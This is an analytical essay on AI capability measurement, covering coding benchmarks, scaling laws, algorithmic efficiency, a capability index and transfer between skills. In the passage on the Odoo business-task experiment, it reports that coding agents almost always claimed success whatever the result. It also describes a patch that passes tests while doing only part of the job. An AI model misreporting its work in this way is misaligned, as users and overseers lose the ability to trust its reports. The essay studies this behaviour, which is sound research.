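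In one task, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of each long warning through it and printed the remaining lines directly. The program behaved correctly, so the patch would have passed unit tests of that behaviour. But it failed a blocker, because a later change to the function would have affected only the first line of those warnings.

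Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, draws on 55% more projects than version 1.1 and has 43% more blockers. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, an agent that fixes a reported bug should also find the same bug in neighbouring code. The table gives Cognition's scores for each model at its best reasoning effort.

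| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

The two leading models scored 9 to 11 points lower on the harder version than on the older one, while the other six scored 19 to 27 points lower, so large differences between models had not shown up on the older version. These scores predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

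No patch can score above 100%, so at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's patches must have cleared every blocker. The table includes no human score for comparison, but a skilled contributor might also score well below 100%, since METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged.

FrontierCode has weaknesses too. Its developer, Cognition, sells a coding agent, and outsiders can't inspect the private tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* takes its scores from Cognition, so it isn't an independent check. Lu and colleagues claim that FrontierCode's rate of wrongly accepted solutions is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's, but elsewhere in the same article they apply the 81% to wrongly rejected solutions as well.

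MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, also avoids over-narrow tests. The agent has to recreate a whole program without seeing its source code, and hidden tests check whether the two programs produce the same output, so the agent can name and arrange its functions however it likes. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, and Epoch AI says leading models from a year earlier would have solved about 30%. The original programs are public, so models may have remembered some of their code, although initial tests by MirrorCode's developers suggest that memory doesn't account for most of the results.

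### How much of the rise survives

Uncorrected scores on SWE-bench Pro rose 64 points in under a year, from 23.3% for GPT-5 to 87.1% for Opus 4.8. A deliberately harsh correction reduces the rise to 25 points, about two-fifths of the original. It raises GPT-5's score to about 48%, by adding the roughly 25 points that the score varied between harnesses in the CAIS tests, and lowers Opus 4.8's to 73%, its score with look-ups blocked.

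If only two-thirds of those points carried over to code that maintainers would merge, as in METR's study, about a quarter of the original rise would remain. That estimate is probably too low, because it corrects Opus 4.8's score for look-ups but not GPT-5's, and because the broken tasks left Opus 4.8 little room to score above 73%. METR's two-thirds figure comes from models in a single harness. It also doesn't correct for memory, which could make the estimate too high, since a maintainer would probably accept a human fix that the model had remembered.

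Better programming, mostly on small, clearly described jobs, therefore probably accounts for between a quarter and two-thirds of the points gained since 2024. The range is rough because the studies used different models and benchmarks. This uncertainty matters a lot when comparing models a few points apart, but much less when comparing models released years apart. In 2023, Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench. Opus 4.8 solved 73% of the generally larger tasks in SWE-bench Pro, even with look-ups blocked.

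## What produced the gains, and can they be predicted?

Developers produced the gains in coding and image recognition partly by training larger models on more data with more computing power, and partly by finding methods that achieve more with the same resources. Adding resources has reduced error so regularly that researchers can use a formula to forecast the effect.

### How error falls as training grows

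Researchers call the formula a scaling law. In its common form,

error = *a* / *x*ᵇ + *c*

where *x* is the amount of one input. That can be the number of training examples, the number of weights in the model, or the compute, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The constant *c* is error that no amount of input removes, for example because some of the test's official answers are wrong. The rest is reducible error, and the exponent *b* sets how fast it shrinks.

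To halve the reducible error, a developer has to multiply the input by 2^(1/*b*). If the exponent *b* is 0.5, that means 2² = 4 times as much input. If it is 0.1, that means 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much, and halving the error again takes another factor of 1,024, for a total of about a million times the original input.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured these exponents at the Chinese technology company Baidu. For vision, they trained ResNets on subsets of ImageNet with between one and 800 pictures per category, and searched for the best network size for each subset. With fewer than about 25 pictures per category, the networks did little better than guessing. Above that, error fell as a power of the number of pictures. The last column of the table uses the formula with *c* set to zero, because the team had not yet reached a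 floor on any of these tasks.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | Top-5 error | 0.488 | about 4 times |
| Classifying images | Top-1 error | 0.309 | about 9 times |
| Recognising speech | Wrong characters | 0.299 | about 10 times |
| Translating German to English | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | about 225 times |
| Predicting the next word | Prediction loss | 0.066 | about 39,000 times |

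The rows measure different things, so the last one doesn't mean that language models barely improve. Prediction loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to the word that comes next. A small fall in the average loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do. The two vision rows come from the same networks and photographs and differ only in the number of guesses allowed, so an exponent depends partly on the scoring rule.

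Better network designs lowered error at every dataset size but didn't change the exponent. For example, two quite different designs for predicting words had almost the same exponent. If that holds generally, a better design reduces the data needed to reach a given error by a constant factor, but halving the error again still takes the same multiple of data as before.

### Where the curve flattens

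Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, extended the measurements to far larger models. A vision transformer is a network that applies attention to patches of a picture. The Google team trained versions with between five million and two billion weights on up to three billion pictures. The lowest error at each level of compute followed a power law across more than a hundredfold range of compute, then began to level off. The largest model reached 90.45% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet.

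The curve also flattened at the low end, because a model with almost no training can get some answers right by always naming the most common category. Zhai and colleagues therefore used the form *a* / (*C* + *d*)ᵇ + *c*, where *C* is compute and *d* accounts for these correct answers. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) makes a similar adjustment in its scaling law for models that, like CLIP, classify ImageNet pictures from written descriptions.

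Model size, training data and compute have to grow together. Zhai and colleagues tested how well trained models could classify ImageNet pictures after seeing ten labelled examples per category. A model with 5.5 million weights scored 51.6% after training on 30 million pictures and 52.1% after training on three billion, so it was too small to benefit much from the extra data. With the same increase in data, a model with 303 million weights improved from 72.2% to 81.5%. When this larger model trained on the smaller collection for ten times as long, the extra compute lowered its score from 72.2% to 67.2%.

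### How much came from better methods

One way to separate the effect of better methods from that of scale is to fix a level of performance and measure the compute needed to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet on ImageNet took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, halving about every 16 months. At the pace of Moore's law, the historical trend in computer chips, hardware would have become about 11 times more efficient over the same period. Multiplied together, the two gains would come to a factor of nearly 500.

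Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated a faster pace. They fitted a statistical model to more than a hundred published image classifiers to predict accuracy from training compute, number of training pictures and year of publication. They attributed the improvement associated with publication year to better methods. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.5 per year (roughly 1.4 to 10).

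Erdil and Besiroglu also divided the credit for the gains between methods, compute and data. These factors reinforce one another, so the credit each one gets depends on the order in which they are counted. Suppose more compute alone would add 5 points of accuracy, better methods alone would add 10, and both together would add 20. Compute gets credit for 5 points if it is counted first, but 10 if it is counted after methods. Erdil and Besiroglu averaged the credit over every possible order, which in this example gives compute 7.5 points and methods 12.5. Some of their results are below. ViT-e is a very large vision transformer.

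| Improvement | Better methods | More compute | More data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none added |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |

Methods mattered most in the early years, but scale became more important later. The share of the gains credited to each is a rough estimate, because the dataset is small and very different parameter values sometimes fit it almost equally well. Erdil and Besiroglu also assumed that methods improved at a constant pace, so their estimate can't show whether that pace changed.

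The halving time also depends on the accuracy chosen. In the same statistical model, it is 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, 5.4 months for 84% and 0.7 months for 88%. Early designs might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach 88%, so the model attributes reaching it almost entirely to better methods. An easier target, such as AlexNet's accuracy, gives a longer halving time and attributes less of the gain to methods.

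Some methods are useful only at scale, which blurs the division further. Erdil and Besiroglu describe an experiment in which Karpathy updated a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. Modern techniques cut its error by more than half with no extra data or compute, but a miniature vision transformer using the same compute performed poorly. So although vision transformers are a better method on modern computers, they may be a worse one on a computer from 1989.

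For language models, the estimates are even less certain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much the score rises with compute when methods stay the same, and counted any further rise as progress in methods. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, but the range runs from a factor of 1, which would mean methods haven't improved at all, to a factor of 50.

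Most of the uncertainty comes from the first step, which relies on just four models from each generation. The first generation implies a reduction of about five times a year, the second about four, and Llama 3.1 about twenty. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the last figure but had no strong reason to drop it. Their "methods" also include better training data, because models in the same Llama generation share their data as well as their design.

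By the central estimates, better methods would raise the index by about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed, while the best models gained about 0.55 a year. Methods would therefore account for roughly half the progress, close to their share in vision. But the true value of the 0.3 estimate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

### Training a model with tests

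Larger models and better designs have helped both vision and coding. Code also suits reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts instead of from examples to imitate. A typical round of this training goes as follows:

1. The developer chooses a programming task that comes with tests.
2. The model writes several different programs, say eight.
3. A computer runs each program against the tests.
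4. A program that passes every test earns a reward of 1, and any other program earns 0.
5. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward. If two of the eight programs pass, the average is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25.
6. The software adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in the successful programs become more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

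If all eight programs fail, or all eight pass, every score in step 5 is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need tasks that the model solves some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. They can train a coding agent in the same way, by rewarding a whole session of searching, editing and testing. But a single reward at the end provides less information, because it doesn't identify which of the agent's fifty steps were useful.

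Nobody has to write a reference answer or read the attempts, so a developer can run millions of them. Training can also reward solutions that no person has written. But it rewards only what the tests check, so it does little to discourage the kind of clumsy or overlong code that maintainers rejected in METR's study.

### Does automatic checking explain coding's lead?

The ease of checking code could explain why systems that repair large software projects still miscount rings in a picture. The comparison is loose because the two skills have no common scale and image classification tests reached their ceiling years before coding tests did.

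Many visual tasks are just as easy to check automatically as code, so the difference between coding and perception can't simply be that code has automatic checks and perception doesn't. The program that laid out the ActiveVision puzzles also set the correct answers, so a developer could use such a program to reward a model for solving them. Fu and colleagues had correct answers for their computer-drawn clocks too, but the training didn't carry over to photographs of real clocks.

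These results fit a narrower claim better, that easy checks help most when the training tasks closely resemble real use. A program written for a training exercise is a real program, but a drawn clock lacks the glare, odd angles and unusual hands of a photographed one. A person usually has to label photographs to provide reliable answers for them.

Coding's lead may also have other causes. The web contains a huge amount of public code, companies pay well for coding tools, and a language model can read code directly, whereas a picture must first pass through an image encoder that may lose details. These explanations lead to different predictions. If automatic checking is the main reason, skills that are hard to mark, such as judging the quality of an argument, should lag behind coding even though they involve only text. Equally fast progress in those skills would be evidence against that explanation.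 If the image encoder is the main obstacle, perception should lag even after heavy training on realistic pictures with reliable answers.

The existing evidence doesn't settle whether training with automatic checks produced the gains. METR's study found weak evidence that test scores rose faster than maintainers' acceptance, as one would expect if training improves what the tests check. GPT-6 Astra traces lines much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows that perception can also improve quickly. Whether automatic checks produced that improvement depends on how OpenAI trained the model.

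### How well have the trends predicted progress?

In 2017, Hestness and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.309 for the fall in image-classification error as training data grows. A 152-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures has a top-1 error of about 22%. If that error fell with the same exponent and had no floor, training on three billion pictures would reduce it to about 2%. The best model that Zhai and colleagues later trained on that many pictures had an error of 9.55%.

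It isn't a clean test, since their network had a different design and noisier training labels. But much of the shortfall probably comes from ImageNet itself. Vasudevan and colleagues judged only about 2% of a similarly accurate model's answers to be really wrong. The close match with the forecast may be luck. Still, a flawed test can make a forecast of an ability look badly wrong.

Forecasters can try to estimate the floor from early results, but several floors may fit those results equally well. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, fitted scaling laws to the error of a vision transformer that had seen up to 500 million training examples, then checked the laws' forecasts for one to two billion. Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 nearly overlapped on the early results. An exponent of 0.24 fitted those results best, but 0.40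 gave the best forecast.

Halving the reducible error takes about 18 times as many examples if the exponent is 0.24, and fewer than six times as many if it is 0.40. Yet the curve with the 0.40 exponent predicts worse results in the long run, because a steeper curve can match the same early points only if it levels off at a higher error. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should judge a scaling law by how well it predicts results that weren't used to fit it.

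Forecasts of language model performance have also been too low. Ho and colleagues drew a straight line through the index scores of the best models up to September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated scores over the following year. They attribute the difference to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that set a new high after September 2024 was a reasoning model.

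The researchers chose a starting date just before reasoning models appeared, which makes this a hard test for a straight-line projection. They also found that the pace of improvement nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That finding is less secure, because the same method falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories. But a new training method can evidently make a trend out of date within months, and no one could have predicted its arrival from the earlier index scores.

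### Why a smooth trend doesn't give a date

A forecaster who gets the overall trend right can still be wrong about when a particular ability will arrive, because prediction loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose a skill affects only one token in 10,000, and learning it reduces the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0.1. The model has gone from hopeless to excellent at that skill, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.0005, which is too little to notice on a chart.

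An average can also be smooth when individual results are erratic. *EdgeBench* (2026), a study by the technology company ByteDance, gave five models 134 long tasks in areas such as software engineering, science and office work. The models could work on each task for 12 hours and get feedback on their attempts. On individual tasks, scores stayed flat for hours, jumped suddenly or fell back. The average score across all tasks followed an S-shaped curve so closely that the first 6.5 hours of scores predicted the rest to within one point out of 100.

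That accuracy is less remarkable than it sounds, because ByteDance averaged each agent's best score so far, which can only rise, and three other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well. The experiment also measured improvement during a task, not from one model to the next. But the same statistical effect can occur across generations of models, and a steady rise in the average doesn't show which task will improve next.

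To turn an index into a date, a forecaster also has to know how difficult the task is. Ho and colleagues model a benchmark score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. If capability rises by 0.55 units a year, an error of 0.3 units in the difficulty moves the predicted date by more than six months. At the slower pace from before April 2024, it moves the date by about ten months.

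Difficulty is hardest to estimate for tasks that no system can yet do, which are the ones forecasters most want to know about. When every model scores near zero, the scores look much the same whether the best model is just short of success or several years away. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. If so, dates forecast from those estimates would be too late.

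## Do gains in coding and vision come with gains in other abilities?

Forecasts based on a capability index use one number to describe most of what a model can do. This works fairly well because models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. But this correlation doesn't show that getting better at coding makes a model better at anything else. The pupils who are best at maths in a school may also be among the best at French because some pupils work harder at everything. To find out whether maths lessons improve pupils' French, a researcher would have to give half of them extra maths and then test everyone's French.

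In specialised models, gains in one ability generally don't come with gains in others. ResNet set a record on ImageNet, but it couldn't write code or answer a question about a photograph. Much of the progress in vision since 2015, including in face recognition, came from specialised models. The question is open only for general-purpose models, which learn many skills in the same training.

### One number for many tests

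The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the method that Ho and colleagues developed. In the formula given earlier, a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. A computer adjusts all of these numbers together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can still compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

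The scale is arbitrary, like that of a thermometer, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Suppose a model scores 59% on WeirdML. Solving the formula for *C* gives

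*C* = 145.4 + ln(0.59 / 0.41) / 0.08 ≈ 150

and a model at 150 should score

1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × (150 − 145.4))) ≈ 72%

on ARC-AGI. If it does, one number describes both results. If it scores only 50%, its ARC-AGI result alone would put it at 145.4, and its index would be a compromise that fits neither test exactly.

The formula, which rates each model's capability with a single number, accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures are slightly inflated because Ho and colleagues had fitted the formula to the same scores. They also tried to predict models' time horizons, fitting the relationship on about 60% of the models and testing it on the rest. Capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for individual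 benchmarks. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified alone were less accurate than guessing the average time horizon for every model.

Epoch AI has also compared pairs of benchmarks to see how similarly they rank models. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different types. The types were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the comparison provides little evidence about vision.

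In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed this pattern in people. Those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain it. One factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human data. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a similar figure for AI models. It uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captured about half, and its main weights were all positive, so a model with a high sum tends to do well on all the tests that carry those weights.

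Part of that agreement may come from the method. Most models have scores on only some of the tests, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates based on the five most similar models. These estimates follow the existing pattern, so they probably make the main component look stronger. Earlier studies found different numbers of factors. In 2023, Ilic found one in the scores of language models, but Burnell and colleagues found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

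The choice of tests matters even more here. Of the 12 benchmarks with the largest weights in Epoch AI's first component, at least six test mathematics or coding, and none is mainly a test of vision. The "general capability" it measures is therefore general only across a set of tests that includes a lot of mathematics and coding. The index would rise even if only those two skills improved.

### Where the skills diverge

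Epoch AI then looked for a pattern in the variation that the first component left unexplained. The second component has positive weights on tests in which an agent carries out a long series of actions: simulated office work, operating a computer, and playing the factory-building game Factorio. It has negative weights on questions about videos, a visual physics puzzle, and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, which is why the title includes the word "Claudiness".

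The component contrasts vision and mathematics with agentic work rather than with coding in general, since SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, isn't among the seven benchmarks with the largest weights. It therefore doesn't show that models good at coding are bad at vision and mathematics. The component was also only slightly larger than one that random numbers would produce, and Epoch AI calls it borderline.

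Ho and colleagues found a more direct contrast between coding and vision. Given their overall capability, Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, a multimodal benchmark. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google had different priorities.

Epoch AI also calculates separate indexes for software engineering (SWE-ECI) and mathematics (Math-ECI) to compare skills within a model. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimates each model's capability from the software or mathematics tests alone. A SWE-ECI of 167 therefore means that a model does as well on software tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 167.

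Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a general ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 one of 164. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Astra's Math-ECI of 170 was a record. The two models came out within days of each other, so neither had the advantage of being newer.

The differences are small compared with the general trend. Epoch AI estimates that the best general ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, Fable 5.1's three-point lead in software engineering equals two to three months of progress, and the six-point gap between Astra's two specialised scores equals about five months. Fable 5.1's lead may also be within the margin of error. The 90% interval for an older model, o3, runs from 145.3 to 148.5, and specialised scores are probably less certain because they use fewer tests.

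Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have scored higher on software engineering, and lower on mathematics, than on the general index. Because these differences recur across several generations, they are less likely to be due to chance. But the shortfall in mathematics was less than a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so a model that is strong in coding need not be weak in mathematics.

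These scores can't show whether coding has improved faster than other skills over the years, as the hypothesis of narrow gains predicts, because Epoch AI scales the specialised indexes to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. Even if every model's coding had improved twice as fast as its mathematics, the coding and mathematics indexes would still rise together.

The newest models still differ in their strengths, and a model can evidently lead across a broad set of professional tasks without leading at code. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested these models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology, finance, chip design and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but Kan and colleagues describe it as bad at software engineering. The overall ranking depends on the mix of fields, which Kan and colleagues chose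 because they expect advanced AI to matter most there.

### How skills can rise together without transfer

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared coding with scientific knowledge in 34 models from ten companies, released between June 2024 and March 2026. The coding scores came from SWE-bench Verified. The science scores came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions. The correlation was 0.72, and the best-fitting line was

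science score = 0.513 × coding score + 46.4

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 on coding, so the line predicts a science score of 87.8. It actually scored 91.3, which is 3.5 points higher. The errors are often larger than this, and the 95% prediction interval extends about 16 points above and below the line. Amin mostly used the companies' own figures. In a stricter selection of 23 models, the correlation was 0.65.

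Amin describes coding and science abilities as reinforcing each other. The data don't establish that, because the correlation could arise just from newer systems being better at both. In the invented example below, companies work on coding and science separately, and work on one never helps the other.

| Year | Model | Coding score | Science score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20 | 30 |
| 1 | B | 30 | 20 |
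| 2 | C | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | D | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | E | 80 | 90 |
| 3 | F | 90 | 80 |

In every year, the model that is better at coding is worse at science. Yet the correlation between the two skills across all six models is 0.92, because both improve from year to year.

Epoch AI warns about the same effect in its own comparisons, noting that models "separated by years differ on almost any task". Its time-horizon results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any sensible test would rank those two in the same order. Correlations will tend to be lower for a benchmark that covers only recent models, because those models are closer together in time.

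Amin finds that the correlation between coding and science scores is above 0.87 within each company that has at least four models in the data, and takes this as a sign of something deeper than scale. But release dates should have their strongest effect within a company, since each new model usually replaces a worse one. The gain in science that came with each extra point in coding also varies greatly, from 1.15 points at Google to only 0.23 at DeepSeek. These rates should be more alike if better coding were the main cause of better science scores, although estimates from so few models are rough.

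Coding and science scores can also diverge among models released at about the same time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 13.1 points below Amin's line in science, while Claude Opus 4.6, from the same generation, scored 3.5 points above it. Letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer, without any new training, raised its science score by 7.8 points more than the change in its coding score would predict.

Scale, like time, can produce a correlation between abilities. A company with more computing power can train a larger model on more code, science and captioned pictures, and the model may improve at all three without any transfer from coding to science. This would still be evidence of general gains if scaling up also improved skills that the company hadn't specially trained. If the company had to collect new training data for each skill, the improvement would be broad but would have come from many narrow efforts.

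Epoch AI calls these possibilities the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so developers who improve it improve everything. In the contingent world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. The first component would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI sees the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees stronger evidence in the large sums that developers spend on training data for particular industries. If skills transferred freely, much of that spending would be unnecessary. But buying this data could also be an efficient way to improve a general ability, so the spending isn't conclusive evidence.

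One could test this by measuring performance on an unusual task that no developer has trained for and seeing whether the results follow the general index. Such a task is hard to find because outsiders don't know what the training data contained. ActiveVision, the benchmark of puzzles that require people to look around a picture, comes fairly close, but the models all scored too low for the differences between them to mean much.

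### Training on one skill and testing another

Researchers can avoid the problem of dates with a controlled experiment, in which they train two copies of a model that differ only in one kind of training data, then compare them on tasks of another kind. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) cites an experiment of this type by Aryabumi and colleagues, who added code to the text used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Adding code improved the models' results on reasoning tests in ordinary language by up to 8.2%.

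The improvement is relative, so it would raise a score of 50 to about 54, and "up to" means that this was the best result. This is real transfer, but it is far too small on its own to explain the rise of general-purpose models. Developers also already include a lot of code in pretraining, so the result is a better guide to what models gained from their first exposure to code than to what they would gain from more.

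Later training can have much narrower benefits. Training on recorded software repairs raised the SWE-bench scores of the models that Shibaev and colleagues examined, but it lowered their scores on other programming tasks more often than it raised them. The result may differ from Aryabumi and colleagues' because the data were less varied. Code in pretraining can range from calculators to video games, whereas the later training covered one kind of task in one format. If so, whether coding practice helps elsewhere depends on how varied it is, and a model trained heavily on a single benchmark is poor evidence of whether gains in coding generally bring gains in other abilities.

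In vision, Fu and colleagues trained models to read drawn clocks, but the skill did not transfer to photographed clocks, even though the task was the same. This was only one attempt at one skill, however, and CLIP, whose training was varied, transferred much better to new kinds of picture.

Reasoning models could be a much larger case of transfer. Since September 2024, the best general ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, but by only 6 among models without reasoning training. Developers do much of this training on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers. If practice on those subjects taught models to plan, check their work and recover from mistakes, it could help with law or medicine too.

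The index can't confirm this explanation. It contains many mathematics and coding tests, so some of the faster rise would occur even if the training helped with nothing else. Reasoning models also write out much more working before they answer, and this extra computation may help in subjects the training didn't cover. A developer could separate these causes by training some copies of a model only on mathematics and code, giving all the copies the same time to reason, and testing them on unrelated subjects.

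### Doing other work by writing code

Coding could make a system more capable even if it didn't improve any of the model's other skills. A person who can program can use a computer to sort thousands of invoices without getting better at reading invoices. Similarly, Fable 5 solved far more of the ActiveVision puzzles when it could write image-analysis programs, although its own ability to perceive images was the same. Ivanov and colleagues also cite CodeAct, an agent that acts by writing and running Python scripts. It had a 20% higher success rate on non-coding tasks than agents that issued commands in a fixed format.

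Ivanov and colleagues tested how far this holds in ordinary business work. They built a fictional company in Odoo, a program businesses use to keep track of orders, stock, purchases and staff. In one task, two customers want office chairs. The first wants 40 within seven days for at most $12,000, and the second wants 30 within ten days for at most $9,000. The agent has to divide the existing stock between them and have any other chairs it needs made. It must also keep a gross margin of at least 25% and spend as little as possible on supplies. Both budgets allow at most $300 a chair, so each chair can cost the company no more than $225.

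The agent had only a command line, login details for the company's database and basic examples of five types of record. It had to work out the rest of the system by writing and running its own scripts. When it finished, another program compared the database with the correct final state to check whether the agent had met the constraints, found the cheapest plan, followed the company's rules and linked the records properly.

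Ivanov and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty. In an initial trial of ten easy scenarios, such as creating a sales order or choosing the cheapest supplier, Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80%, even though it had no tools designed for Odoo. As the number of decisions and constraints grew, the agents first produced plans that worked but cost too much, and then plans that broke the constraints.

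Many of the failures happened because the code did not match the business problem, as in two cases where the agent's scripts ran without errors. In one, the rules allowed purchases only from American suppliers. The database had a field for each supplier's country, but the script looked for words such as "American" or "Northern" in the supplier's name. In the other, the agent had to dispose of circuit boards with water damage. It assumed without evidence that the company kept them in a fridge, searched for a fridge in the database, found nothing and decided that someone had already thrown the boards away.

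The agents almost always reported success, whatever the result. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that this comes from how models learn to program. A faulty script produces an error message, but a script that buys from the wrong supplier doesn't, so an agent trained to get code working may treat working code as a finished job. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but the explanation fits the maze example from ActiveVision, in which an agent inspected a route that went through a hedge and accepted it.

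The two models also failed in different ways. GPT-5's business plans were at least as good as Sonnet 4.5's, but it made more mistakes in the commands it sent to Odoo and scored lower overall. Better coding would have let GPT-5 use the planning ability it already had. In the hardest scenarios, however, the planning itself broke down, so better coding would have helped less.

Ivanov and colleagues describe the agent's performance on easy tasks as nearly human, but they report no human scores. Some of the harder tasks were difficult even for people to solve without a computer. Both models are more than a year old, and the researchers deliberately gave them a simple harness.

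More recent models do reasonably well on a broader test of office work. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs a version of a benchmark from Zapier, a company whose software connects business applications. GPT-6 Astra completed 69% of it, Grok 4.6 67%, GLM-5.3 62% and GPT-5.6 Sol 60%. Grok 4.6 was only two points behind Astra on this test, but its successor, Grok 4.7, was 14 points behind Astra on FrontierCode 2.0. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, but the contrast suggests that office work takes more than coding skill.

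A high general score also does not mean that a model can replace an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff.

Some programs can be operated only through their windows and menus, so an agent can't do everything through code. OSWorld tests this kind of work by giving an agent a computer desktop and a task, such as editing a document, and then checking whether the computer ended up in the right state. The agent usually works from screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard, so the test combines vision with a long series of decisions.

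In Epoch AI's analysis, models that were unusually good at operating a computer for their general level tended to be worse at the video questions and the visual physics puzzle. OSWorld and a similar test called OSUniverse had large positive weights on the second component, while those two visual tests had negative ones. Finding a labelled button may need much less visual skill than following a moving scene. If so, the main difference between models at operating a computer would be practice at long tasks. This evidence is weak, because the component was barely larger than chance would produce.

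The opposition between these skills may already have disappeared. OpenAI's earlier models scored lowest on Epoch AI's second component, which rises with computer use and falls with mathematics and vision. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims that its new model is the best available at using computers. Astra also set the record for Math-ECI and had the best visual results in the study by Rasheed and colleagues. If OpenAI's claim is right, the earlier models' low scores probably reflected what OpenAI had chosen to train for rather than a conflict between the skills.

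## Can the systems learn tasks they were not trained for?

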